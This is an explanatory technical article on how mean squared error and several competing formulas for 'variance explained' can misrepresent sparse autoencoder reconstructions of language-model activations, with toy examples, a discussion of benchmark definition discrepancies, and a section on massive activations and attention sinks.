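# What mean squared error and variance explained miss when judging sparse autoencoder reconstructions

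## Sparse autoencoders and the error score

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of a larger one as weighted sums of a few directions from a big learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, use SAEs because many of the directions have a recognisable meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found directions in a small language model that respond to Arabic script and to DNA sequences. The rebuilt activation always differs from the original, and papers usually report the difference as the mean squared error or the fraction of variance explained. Both measures are averages, so they can look excellent while much of the activation's finer structure is missing. Readers can therefore be misled when they take a good score as a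 sign that the dictionary has captured what the model represents.

### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token at each layer. Each of these vectors is called an activation, $x$, and has $d$ entries. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, $d$ is 768, and in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B it is 3,584.

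Most activations in SAE research come from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses that name for the sum of a token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer "reads" the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writes" by adding its output to it. Because both operations are linear, the coordinate axes have no special status in principle. Rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix to match, would not change the model's behaviour.

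Between the stream and each layer sits a normalization step, which complicates the picture. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models use a cheaper variant that Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and only rescales:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \odot g, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

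Here $g$ is a learned gain for each entry and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. For any positive number $\alpha$, $\mathrm{RMS}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, so $\alpha$ cancels, and doubling the length of an activation doesn't change the output. The next layer therefore receives information about the direction of $x$ but not its length. Length still has an indirect effect, because later layers add their outputs to the unnormalized stream, and an addition of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

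SAEs often work on activations before the next layer normalizes them. For example, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, took activations from the output of a middle layer in each of ten models. Squared error on such activations depends heavily on their length, which the next layer's normalization divides out.

### Encoder, code and decoder

The case for a dictionary much larger than $d$ rests on a hypothesis called superposition: a network may represent more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction and relying on only a few features being present at once. If so, an activation should be close to a fixed bias plus a weighted sum of a few feature directions. An SAE looks for that sum in two steps:

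$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The first line is the encoder. It turns the $d$ entries of $x$ into a code $z$ with $m$ entries, or latents, where $m$ is much larger than $d$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent $z_j$ has a direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. Together, the columns form the dictionary. Dictionaries vary widely in size. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries have 3,072 latents, of which at most 64 are active on a token, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million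 latents on GPT-4.

SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$. The original choice, ReLU, zeroes negative values and keeps positive ones. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each latent.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z),$$

where $S$ is a penalty on codes with too much activity and $\lambda$ sets its strength. TopK needs no penalty, because $k$ already caps the activity. The first term is the squared error itself. An SAE's headline score is thus usually its own training target, or a rescaled version of it.

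### Error vector, MSE and L0

The error vector is whatever the reconstruction leaves over, $e = x - \hat{x}$. It has the same $d$ entries as the activation and, like the activation, a direction as well as a length. The mean squared error throws the direction away:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\|e\|^2,$$

with the average running over tokens. This is the definition in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), among others. Some code also divides by $d$, which for GPT-2 makes the figure 768 times smaller, so two raw MSE values from different codebases may not be comparable at all.

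Even with a settled definition, an MSE of 40 is neither good nor bad until one knows how large the activations are. The usual remedy is to divide by the error of a trivial rival that always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and one minus it is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

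Several formulas that are not equivalent go by the name "variance explained"; this pooled ratio is the one that Delisle and Tan use.

Papers report L0, the average number of nonzero latents per token, alongside the error, which means little without it. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes faithfulness and sparsity as competing objectives. For a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active latents normally means a worse reconstruction. But Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches $d$. Fair comparisons therefore hold L0 fixed or plot error against L0.

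### Why researchers score the error at all

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, that the field trains on proxies such as sparsity and fidelity because nobody knows the true features inside a language model. Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a single measure of SAE quality, comparable to test loss in ordinary machine learning, but found none satisfactory. They instead used a mixture of signals, including reconstruction error and their own inspection of features. Their argument for using reconstruction error was simply that the aim is to explain what the layer does, so the error should be low.

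If the reconstruction misses most of the activation, the dictionary cannot be a full account of it, but an accurate reconstruction is much weaker evidence that the dictionary is one. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly by having an entry for every possible activation, and would explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly call the curve of sparsity against fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

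Infinite dictionaries are a limiting case, though, and nobody trains one. The more practical weakness comes from the arithmetic of squared error.

### What the average adds together

Take any $d$ perpendicular directions of unit length, $u_1, \dots, u_d$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of an error vector is the sum of its squared components along them. Over $N$ tokens, with $e_t$ the error vector at token $t$,

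$$N \cdot \mathrm{MSE} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \|e_t\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (u_i \cdot e_t)^2$$

The squared errors can be arranged in a grid with a row for each token and a column for each direction, where each cell holds that token's squared error along that direction. The MSE is the sum of all the cells divided by the number of rows. The sum is the same for any full set of perpendicular directions, so an analyst can choose a meaningful set, such as the directions along which the activations vary most. The dictionary's own directions don't work for this because there are more than $d$ of them, so they cannot all be perpendicular, and cross terms between them keep the squared errors from adding up to the total.

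The formula weights every cell equally, so a unit of squared error counts the same wherever it occurs and however it affects the model's computation.

If an SAE reconstructs the activations of two tokens with an error of length 1 each, both errors add 1 to the total squared error, even if the first activation has length 100 and the second has length 2. The error is 1% of the first activation's length and 50% of the second's. After RMSNorm, the next layer receives a nearly perfect copy of the first activation and possibly a badly distorted copy of the second.

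MSE also treats errors of equal length the same, whatever their direction. An error along a direction that later layers don't use has no effect on the model's output, while an equally long error along a direction that affects which of two candidate words the model predicts can change it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) make this their main criticism of the standard training method, arguing that a feature's effect on MSE may not match its importance to the network's performance. In GPT-2, they found a direction of low functional importance that an ordinary SAE reproduced faithfully but that an SAE they had trained to preserve the model's later computation left out.

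MSE and L0 together do not, in general, determine what a reconstruction preserves. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can share a decoder, use one active latent per example and have identical squared error, yet each can be better than the other on some quantity that a linear readout might extract. The construction needs only two dimensions and alters a single diagonal entry in each reconstruction. Because this is an existence proof, it does not show how often trained SAEs differ in this way.

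### Checking at the model's output

The obvious alternative is to put the reconstruction into the model and see what happens. The splice cost is the rise in the model's next-token loss (its cross-entropy, or average surprise at the token that actually comes next) when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ during the forward pass. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole list of next-token probabilities before the replacement, $p$, with the list after it, $q$:

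$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero only if no probability moves, whereas the splice cost can be close to zero even when the probabilities of many other words have shifted.

Braun and colleagues used the KL divergence as a training target and found that SAEs with nearly the same effect on a model's output can have very different squared errors. At layer 6 of GPT-2, they compared an ordinary SAE with one trained only to keep the output probabilities the same. Splicing in the SAEs raised the loss by 0.145 and 0.144 respectively, from an original loss of 3.139. The ordinary SAE used 69.4 active latents per token, while the second used 27.5. But the second SAE had much higher squared error, leaving activations further from the originals at every later layer.

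That last result is also a reason not to judge an SAE by the model's output alone. Braun and colleagues took it as a sign that the model might be reaching similar predictions through different computations, in which case a low splice cost would not show that the SAE had captured the original computation. They therefore added a penalty on squared error at later layers. Still, among SAEs of one kind, squared error and the output measures often move together. Gao and colleagues found that MSE followed a clean power law with both KL divergence and splice cost when they held L0 fixed and varied only dictionary size, though the relation could break when they changed $k$ after training.

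Output measures can also be reported as percentages, which makes them easy to confuse with variance explained. The "loss recovered" score in SAEBench places the spliced model's loss on a scale where 0 is the loss with the activation set to zero and 1 is the original model's loss. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the corresponding score for KL divergence. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on the loss version of this scale, but with that SAE in place, GPT-4's loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

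### "Variance explained: 97%"

Suppose someone has to decide whether to build on a dictionary with a reported variance explained of 97%. Under the pooled formula, the squared error is 3% of the activations' squared distance from their mean. As an unsquared distance, the error is about 17% (the square root of 0.03), which sounds less reassuring.

The line omits the method of measurement, and methods vary. Gao and colleagues centre each activation and scale it to unit length before computing error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues exclude padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a sequence. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) drop roughly the first 200 tokens of every context because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan keep special tokens and the activations' original lengths. The same dictionary could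 get quite different percentages under these four conventions.

A score of 97% variance explained also doesn't show which tokens and directions contain the missing 3%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance, but almost all of that variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Outside PC1, the same SAEs leave 33% of the variance unexplained. Anyone interpreting the 97% needs to find out which formula, tokens and scaling produced it, and then whether the model uses the missing part.

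## Choosing the formula for variance explained

The fraction of variance explained comes from regression, where statisticians call it $R^2$ and usually apply it to a single number per observation, but an activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers per token. Applying the formula to SAEs therefore requires choosing whether to sum over tokens and dimensions before or after dividing, and which mean to subtract. SAE researchers have made these choices in at least five ways, and any of the resulting formulas may be called "explained variance".

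### Five formulas and six tokens

Below, $e_t$ is the error vector at token $t$, $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $N$ activations, and $i$ indexes the $d$ dimensions. Each formula gives an FVU, and the FVE is one minus the FVU.

The pooled formula, already familiar from the previous section, adds everything up and divides once:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_t \|e_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

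The per-token formula divides at every token and then averages the ratios:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{\|e_t\|^2}{\|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

The per-dimension formula computes a separate ratio for each coordinate and averages those:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dim}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \frac{\sum_t e_{t,i}^2}{\sum_t (x_{t,i} - \bar{x}_i)^2}$$

The uncentred formula divides only once, like the pooled one, but measures activations from the origin instead of from their mean:

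$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{uncentred}} = \frac{\sum_t \|e_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t\|^2}$$

The residual-variance formula subtracts the mean error $\bar{e}$ before squaring:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{resid}} = \frac{\sum_t \|e_t - \bar{e}\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

A toy example with six tokens in two dimensions shows how far apart the results can be. The tokens are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their mean is (0, 0). Suppose an SAE reproduces the first coordinate exactly and always outputs zero for the second. It then reconstructs the first two tokens perfectly and outputs (0, 0) for the other four.

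The squared errors add up to 4 and the squared distances from the mean to 22, so the pooled FVE is 1 − 4/22, or 82%. The per-token ratio of squared error to squared distance is 0 for two tokens and 1 for the other four, which averages to 67% and gives an FVE of 33%. The per-dimension formula averages an FVE of 100% on one axis and 0% on the other, which gives 50%.

The uncentred and residual-variance formulas give the same value as the pooled formula here because the activations and the errors both average to zero. Two changes make the formulas disagree. The first adds (10, 0) to every activation and every reconstruction, which leaves the errors unchanged. The second also adds a constant error of one unit along the second axis.

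| Formula | Original tokens | Shifted by (10, 0) | Shifted, with a constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 82% | 82% | 55% |
| Per-token | 33% | 33% | −37% |
| Per-dimension | 50% | 50% | −25% |
| Uncentred | 82% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Residual-variance | 82% | 82% | 82% |

### Dividing at each token

The pooled and per-token formulas use the same ingredients with different weights. Write $s_t = \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2$ for a token's squared distance from the mean and $r_t = \|e_t\|^2 / s_t$ for its own unexplained fraction. The per-token FVU is the plain average of $r_t$, while the pooled FVU is an average weighted by $s_t$:

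$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_t s_t\, r_t}{\sum_t s_t} = \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{token}} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)}{\mathbb{E}[s]}$$

In the example, (3, 0) counts nine times as much as (0, 1) in the pooled score, but both count equally in the per-token score. If relative error is unrelated to distance from the mean, the covariance term is zero and the two formulas agree. If the SAE has lower relative error on tokens far from the mean, as in the example, the pooled FVE is higher.

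There is a reasonable case for weighting tokens equally. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, use the per-token formula for SAEs trained on models such as CLIP, which maps images and captions into a shared space. They value it because it doesn't depend on the size of the activations and focuses on the proportion captured in each instance. A few huge activations can't dominate the score. But the formula divides by distance from the mean, whereas RMSNorm divides by distance from the origin, so the ratio doesn't match the relative error the next layer receives either.

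The per-token formula can give extreme values when tokens are close to the mean. Suppose the toy data also include tokens at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), and the SAE reconstructs each with an error of length 1. The ratio of squared error to squared distance from the mean is then 1/0.01, or 100, for each token. The pooled FVE falls from 82% to 73%, while the per-token FVE falls from 33% to −2,450%. A token exactly at the mean makes the formula divide by zero.

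Programmers often use a small constant to prevent division by zero. The Kempner Institute's *Metrics for Dictionary Learning*, the documentation for a dictionary-learning software library, lists relative-error functions with a default constant of one millionth. A constant that small would prevent division by zero here but barely change a ratio of 100. Ratios this extreme are probably rare in real activations, which have hundreds of dimensions, because a token would need to be close to the mean in all of them at once. Still, anyone using the per-token formula should check the largest ratios before trusting the average.

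When every token is equally far from the mean, the weights are equal and the two formulas give the same result. This may be roughly true in Dhimoïla and colleagues' CLIP experiments, where MSE and $R^2$ add up to 1 for all six SAE designs at both dictionary sizes. This would happen if all the embeddings lay about one unit from their mean. Residual-stream activations include massive outliers, so their distances from the mean are far from equal.

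### The 2025 notice about SAELens and SAEBench

In 2025 Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, publicly pointed out that people were using different definitions of explained variance. He reported that the widely used SAE library SAELens and the widely used benchmark SAEBench both used the per-token formula. He considered the pooled formula the sensible one, and said that neither he nor his colleague Lucius Bushnaq could think of a nice quantity that the per-token version corresponds to. He also mentioned the per-dimension formula, crediting Josh Engels for pointing it out.

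The notice mattered because many people rely on these tools. Karvonen and colleagues released more than 200 SAEs alongside SAEBench, and Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard suite for evaluating SAEs.

Commenters discussed whether the per-token formula was a definition or a mistake. One would have been very surprised if it were not a bug, since the result is not a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be close to zero. Another at first read the code as the textbook formula, because it computed one minus a residual sum of squares over a total sum of squares. Heimersheim explained that those sums ran over the dimensions of each vector, and that a later line averaged the ratios over tokens. His impression was that people saw the formulas as alternatives and had to pick one. He said he was in touch with the SAEBench authors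 about changing the calculation or offering both versions.

Heimersheim also computed both scores for a set of SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of a small model. Within a layer they were roughly proportional, with a different ratio at each layer. The covariance equation suggests why. Dividing it through by the per-token FVU gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{pooled}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{token}}} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)}{\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[s]}$$

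If all the SAEs at one layer favour distant tokens to a similar degree, the right-hand side is about the same for all of them. Another layer has a different spread of distances, so its ratio differs. Heimersheim concluded that the choice of formula makes little difference when comparing SAEs, provided one uses the same formula throughout. His evidence supports this for SAEs at the same layer, but it doesn't justify comparing a per-token score at one layer with a pooled score at another, or converting between them with a fixed factor.

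The name "explained variance" does not show which formula a given version of these tools uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) define explained variance with the pooled formula in *SynthSAEBench*, an extension of SAELens that tests SAEs on artificial data. *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the public description of the SAEBench package, warns that the code will keep changing as SAELens and other libraries do, and points to a separate frozen version for reproducing the published results. Anyone quoting a score from either tool should therefore record the version, and should recompute both scores when comparing an old one with a new one.

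### A clustering result that changed with the definition

Heimersheim found the discrepancy through his own error. He wanted to know whether a high FVE is evidence that activations are sums of sparse features, or whether grouping similar activations would give an equally high FVE. He grouped them with K-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. Replacing an activation with its centre is much like using an SAE with a single active latent.

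He ran K-means with 4,096 and 16,384 clusters on Pythia-70M, a small open model with 512-dimensional activations, and compared the results with SAE scores from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their evaluations. In his first post, he reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched it. This would have counted against SAEs, because clustering uses only one active latent per activation.

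One of the comparison's two mistakes was that Heimersheim had not subtracted the mean when computing the variance. Subtracting it lowered the FVE from 90.2% to 87.4% with 16,384 clusters at layer 3, and from 80.4% to 72.0% with 4,096 clusters at layer 4. Heimersheim called this change minor, but at layer 4 it raised the unexplained share by more than 40%, from 19.6% to 28.0%.

His more serious mistake was scoring the clusters with a pooled formula and the SAEs with the per-token one. When he applied the pooled formula to both, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, which was comparable to the basic SAEs but below the better ones, which often exceeded 90%. He withdrew the original claim and described the corrected result as "neither evidence in favour of SAEs nor against". He also cautioned that the SAEs in the comparison may have been weak, with fairly small dictionaries.

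The correction did not change the clusters or the SAEs. The apparent finding about how language models represent information came largely from dividing before averaging on one side of the graph and after averaging on the other.

### Dividing in each dimension

The per-dimension formula weights every coordinate equally. Delisle and Tan note that the pooled formula is a variance-weighted average over directions, so it gives the most weight to directions in which activations vary most.

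Equal weights have some appeal when a few coordinates contain massive activations. In a model with 3,584 dimensions, one enormous coordinate can dominate the pooled denominator, but it contributes only one of 3,584 ratios to the per-dimension average. In the toy example, if the last four tokens lie 0.01 from the origin instead of 1 and the SAE still loses them completely, the pooled FVE rises from 82% to 99.998%, while the per-dimension FVE stays at 50%. The pooled figure is badly misleading if later layers use the second axis, but the per-dimension figure is badly misleading if that axis is only noise.

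Unlike the other four formulas, the per-dimension score changes under rotation. If we rotate the original six tokens and their reconstructions by 45 degrees, each new axis has a total squared distance of 11 and a total squared error of 2. The per-dimension FVE rises from 50% to 82%, although the geometry of the data and the errors is the same. The coordinate axes of the residual stream have no special status in principle, so a score that changes under rotation partly reflects the choice of coordinate system.

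Nearly constant coordinates also cause a problem, similar to that of tokens near the mean, because dividing by almost no variance turns a tiny error into a huge ratio. Choosing directions deliberately, for instance by their variance, is a better way to measure how well an SAE reconstructs minor directions than using the model's own axes.

### Leaving the mean in the denominator

An SAE can reproduce the average activation with its decoder bias alone, and the uncentred formula counts this as variance explained. In the shifted example, an SAE with no active latents that outputs (10, 0) for every token scores 96.5% under the uncentred formula and zero under the pooled formula. Zero seems fairer, because the SAE has not distinguished any token from any other.

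The two scores are linked by the share of the activations' squared length that comes from variation around the mean:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{uncentred}} = \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} \times \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t\|^2}$$

The factor is never greater than one, so the uncentred formula never gives a lower score than the centred one. In Heimersheim's clustering logs from a real model, the unexplained fraction without mean subtraction is about 78% of the corrected one at layer 3 and about 70% at layer 4, for both numbers of clusters. The mean activation therefore accounts for roughly 22% of the average squared length at layer 3 and 30% at layer 4. Uncentred scores from these two layers are not directly comparable, because the formula reduces the unexplained fraction by a different proportion at each layer.

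*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses the uncentred formula and is unusually open about it. Its appendix calls the score explained variance "as is customary" but adds that the activations are not centred, so the score is the fraction of their squared norm that the reconstruction recovers. (The score also leaves out massive-activation tokens.) "Fraction of squared norm recovered" would be a better name wherever this formula appears, because the formula doesn't measure a share of variance. The quantity is still worth measuring, since a model uses the whole activation, including its mean.

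A related mistake is to call an array library's variance function on the whole table of activations without specifying that it should work column by column. The function then subtracts a single mean from every entry instead of a separate mean for each dimension. In the shifted example, that mean is 5, halfway between the averages of the first and second coordinates, and the FVE comes out at 98.8%.

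### Constant errors

Any set of errors splits exactly into a constant part and a part that varies from token to token:

$$\sum_t \|e_t\|^2 = N\|\bar{e}\|^2 + \sum_t \|e_t - \bar{e}\|^2$$

The pooled formula counts both the constant and varying parts of the error, while the residual-variance formula counts only the varying part. In the last column of the table, the constant part is 6, the varying part is 4, and the total squared distance is 22. The unexplained fraction is therefore 10/22 under the pooled formula and 4/22 under the residual-variance formula, the same as without the constant error.

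Two papers from 2026 use the residual-variance formula. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) calculate the variance of the error in each dimension over all scored tokens, add these variances up, and divide by the same sum for the activations. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same definition, alongside an MSE that includes constant errors. A badly set decoder bias would therefore worsen an SAE's MSE in that paper but not its explained variance. Other programmers may use this formula by accident, because standard variance functions subtract the mean of their input, even when the input is a table of errors.

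The residual-variance score and the pooled FVU usually differ little on the training data. If the average error weren't zero, the SAE could lower its squared error by adding that average to its decoder bias, and training pushes it to do so. The two scores can differ more when researchers test the SAE on a different kind of text or a modified version of the model, where the average activation may have moved. A constant error then adds the same unwanted vector to every token when the reconstruction replaces the original. The model may or may not be sensitive to that vector, but the evaluation should show it. Researchers can do this by reporting $\|\bar{e}\|^2$ as a share of the variance next to the residual-variance score, since the two add up to the pooled FVU.

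### Scores below zero

FVE can be at most 100%, but it has no lower limit. A negative pooled score means that the SAE does worse than always predicting the mean activation.

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the image representations of a CLIP model, where it left 22% of the variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.22). After they fine-tuned the model to classify images, the same SAE had an FVU of 1.28 on the new representations, which is an FVE of −28%. When they averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, the FVU was 0.65. The SAE was the same in every test, and the negative score was an informative sign that the representations had moved away from those it was trained to reconstruct.

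The main text of the paper describes an FVU above 1 as worse than a baseline that predicts the zero vector, but the pooled formula in the appendix uses the mean as the baseline. Predicting zero has a pooled FVU of $1 + \|\bar{x}\|^2/V$, where $V$ is the average squared distance from the mean. This exceeds 1 whenever the mean is not zero, and it is about 28 in the shifted toy data. A reconstruction with an FVU of 1.28 is therefore worse than predicting the mean, but it is worse than predicting zero only if the squared length of the mean is less than 28% of $V$.

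A negative score is harder to interpret under the per-token and per-dimension formulas. In the last column of the table, both scores are below zero while the pooled FVE is 55%. A handful of tokens near the mean, or one almost constant coordinate, can also make these scores negative when the reconstruction is otherwise good. Replacing negative scores with zero removes the warning in every case.

### Batch means and averages of batches

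Large evaluations process activations in batches. It is convenient to compute the mean and the FVE within each batch, but either shortcut can change the reported FVE.

If we split the six tokens into the batches (3, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−3, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), the batch means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each batch has a total squared distance of 8 from its own mean and a squared error of 2, so its FVE is 75%, compared with 82% for all six tokens together. Subtracting batch means removes the differences between batches from the denominator, so reproducing those differences no longer raises the SAE's FVE.

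Averaging the ratios of separate batches adds a second distortion. If the batches are instead three opposite pairs, (3, 0) with (−3, 0) and then two pairs of short tokens, their FVEs are 100%, 0% and 0%. The average is 33%, the same as under the per-token formula. Dividing batch by batch falls between the pooled and per-token formulas, and it becomes more like the per-token one as the batches get smaller and more uniform. With thousands of well-shuffled tokens in each batch, both distortions should be slight. They matter more when a batch holds a single document, whose activations may have their own mean.

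There is no need to accept either distortion, because the total variance can come from running sums. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write it as

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2$$

A program can keep three running totals, of the activation vectors, their squared lengths and the squared errors, and divide once at the end. When the mean is large, the two terms on the right are nearly equal and rounding errors can make their difference inaccurate, so the totals need high numerical precision.

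Using a batch mean is less of a problem in a training loss. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses one to scale an auxiliary term that revives unused latents, but measures FVU separately, on a fixed set of 65,536 activations and again on about a million fresh ones. On the larger set, eight training runs had FVUs between 0.1128 and 0.1131 at layer 3, and between 0.1543 and 0.1559 at layer 4. If a change of formula moved the score by even one percentage point, that shift would be much larger than the differences between runs at either layer.

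### The dimension factor in MSE

The definition of raw MSE also varies, because only some code divides it by $d$. Dhimoïla et al. and *Attribution Graphs* both use the usual definition for vectors, which omits the division.

The factor of $d$ cancels out of an FVU if the numerator and denominator follow the same convention. If they don't, the FVU is off by a factor of $d$. Averaging only the numerator makes the FVU too small, so the reconstruction looks better than it is. In the toy example, averaging the errors over two dimensions while summing the variance turns an FVE of 82% into 91%. With GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the same mistake would turn a correct FVE of 80% into 99.97%. This mistake is the first thing to check for when a score is surprisingly close to perfect.

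The convention also affects training. Dividing only the squared error by 768 makes the sparsity penalty 768 times stronger relative to the error term in the loss. Someone who copies a penalty coefficient $\lambda$ from a codebase with a different convention, without rescaling it, will train a very different SAE.

### Current practice and a sensible default

The field has not converged. Of the five formulas, the per-dimension one is the only one missing from the 2026 papers below.

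| Formula | Used in 2026 by |
|---|---|
| Pooled | Delisle and Tan; Morelli and colleagues; Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
| Per-token | Dhimoïla and colleagues |
| Uncentred | *Deep Latents, Long Memory* |
| Residual-variance | Luo and colleagues; *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* |

*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses the pooled formula, and interprets a score near 1 as a sign that the reconstruction keeps nearly all the information in the original embedding. The formula does not support that interpretation, because in the example with the shrunken second axis, the pooled FVE was 99.998% even though the SAE had lost everything that distinguished four of the six tokens from one another.

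The pooled formula with one mean for the whole evaluation set is the best default for the main reported score. A score of zero means that the squared error is the same as if every activation were replaced by the mean. The formula counts constant errors, and its result does not change if the axes are rotated or the origin is moved. It gives the most weight to the tokens farthest from the mean, so the choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of formula.

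A paper should state the formula it used for variance explained, since the name alone doesn't identify it. If only the code is available, running it on the six shifted tokens with the constant error is a quick way to identify the formula, because each of the five gives a different result (55%, −37%, −25%, 98.4% and 82%).

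## Deciding which tokens to count

In many language models, about 1% of tokens have activations so far from the mean that they account for most of the variance. The pooled score therefore depends mainly on how well the SAE reconstructs these tokens. For one set of GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan measured a pooled FVE of 99.6% on all tokens and 90.6% without the outliers.

### Massive activations

The outlying tokens are large because a few entries in their activation vectors are enormous. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these entries "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, using "activation" to mean a single entry of the vector rather than the whole vector. Under their working definition, an entry is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

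In measurements of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the median activation magnitude was 0.2 and the largest was 2,622. Squaring widens this gap, so a vector with 4,096 entries of median size would have a squared length of about 164, while the largest entry alone contributes 6.9 million.

The massive entries always sit in the same few dimensions of a given model, whatever the text. In LLaMA2-7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. Which tokens carry them depends on the model. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, they appear only on the starting token. They also appear on the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B, and on punctuation and words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of", in Mixtral-8x7B.

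Massive activations appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B they emerge at layer 2 and keep nearly the same values until layer 30, so the training data for an SAE on almost any middle layer will include them. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), certain feed-forward layers create them, and the residual stream alone then carries them forward.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why massive activations are so common at the first position. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it can attend only to itself. The attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map pushes almost any token towards the direction that makes the feed-forward layer produce massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the vocabulary produces them when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can produce them in the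 same way, because many attention heads at those tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

### Attention sinks

An attention head takes a weighted average over the tokens available to it, and the softmax makes the weights add up to one. Even when none of those tokens has information useful to the head, the weight must go somewhere. Researchers call the tokens that receive this excess weight "attention sinks". These are usually the tokens with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrated on two such tokens from layer 3 onwards, immediately after the massive activations appeared. The scores that go into the softmax were slightly positive for these tokens and mostly negative for the others.

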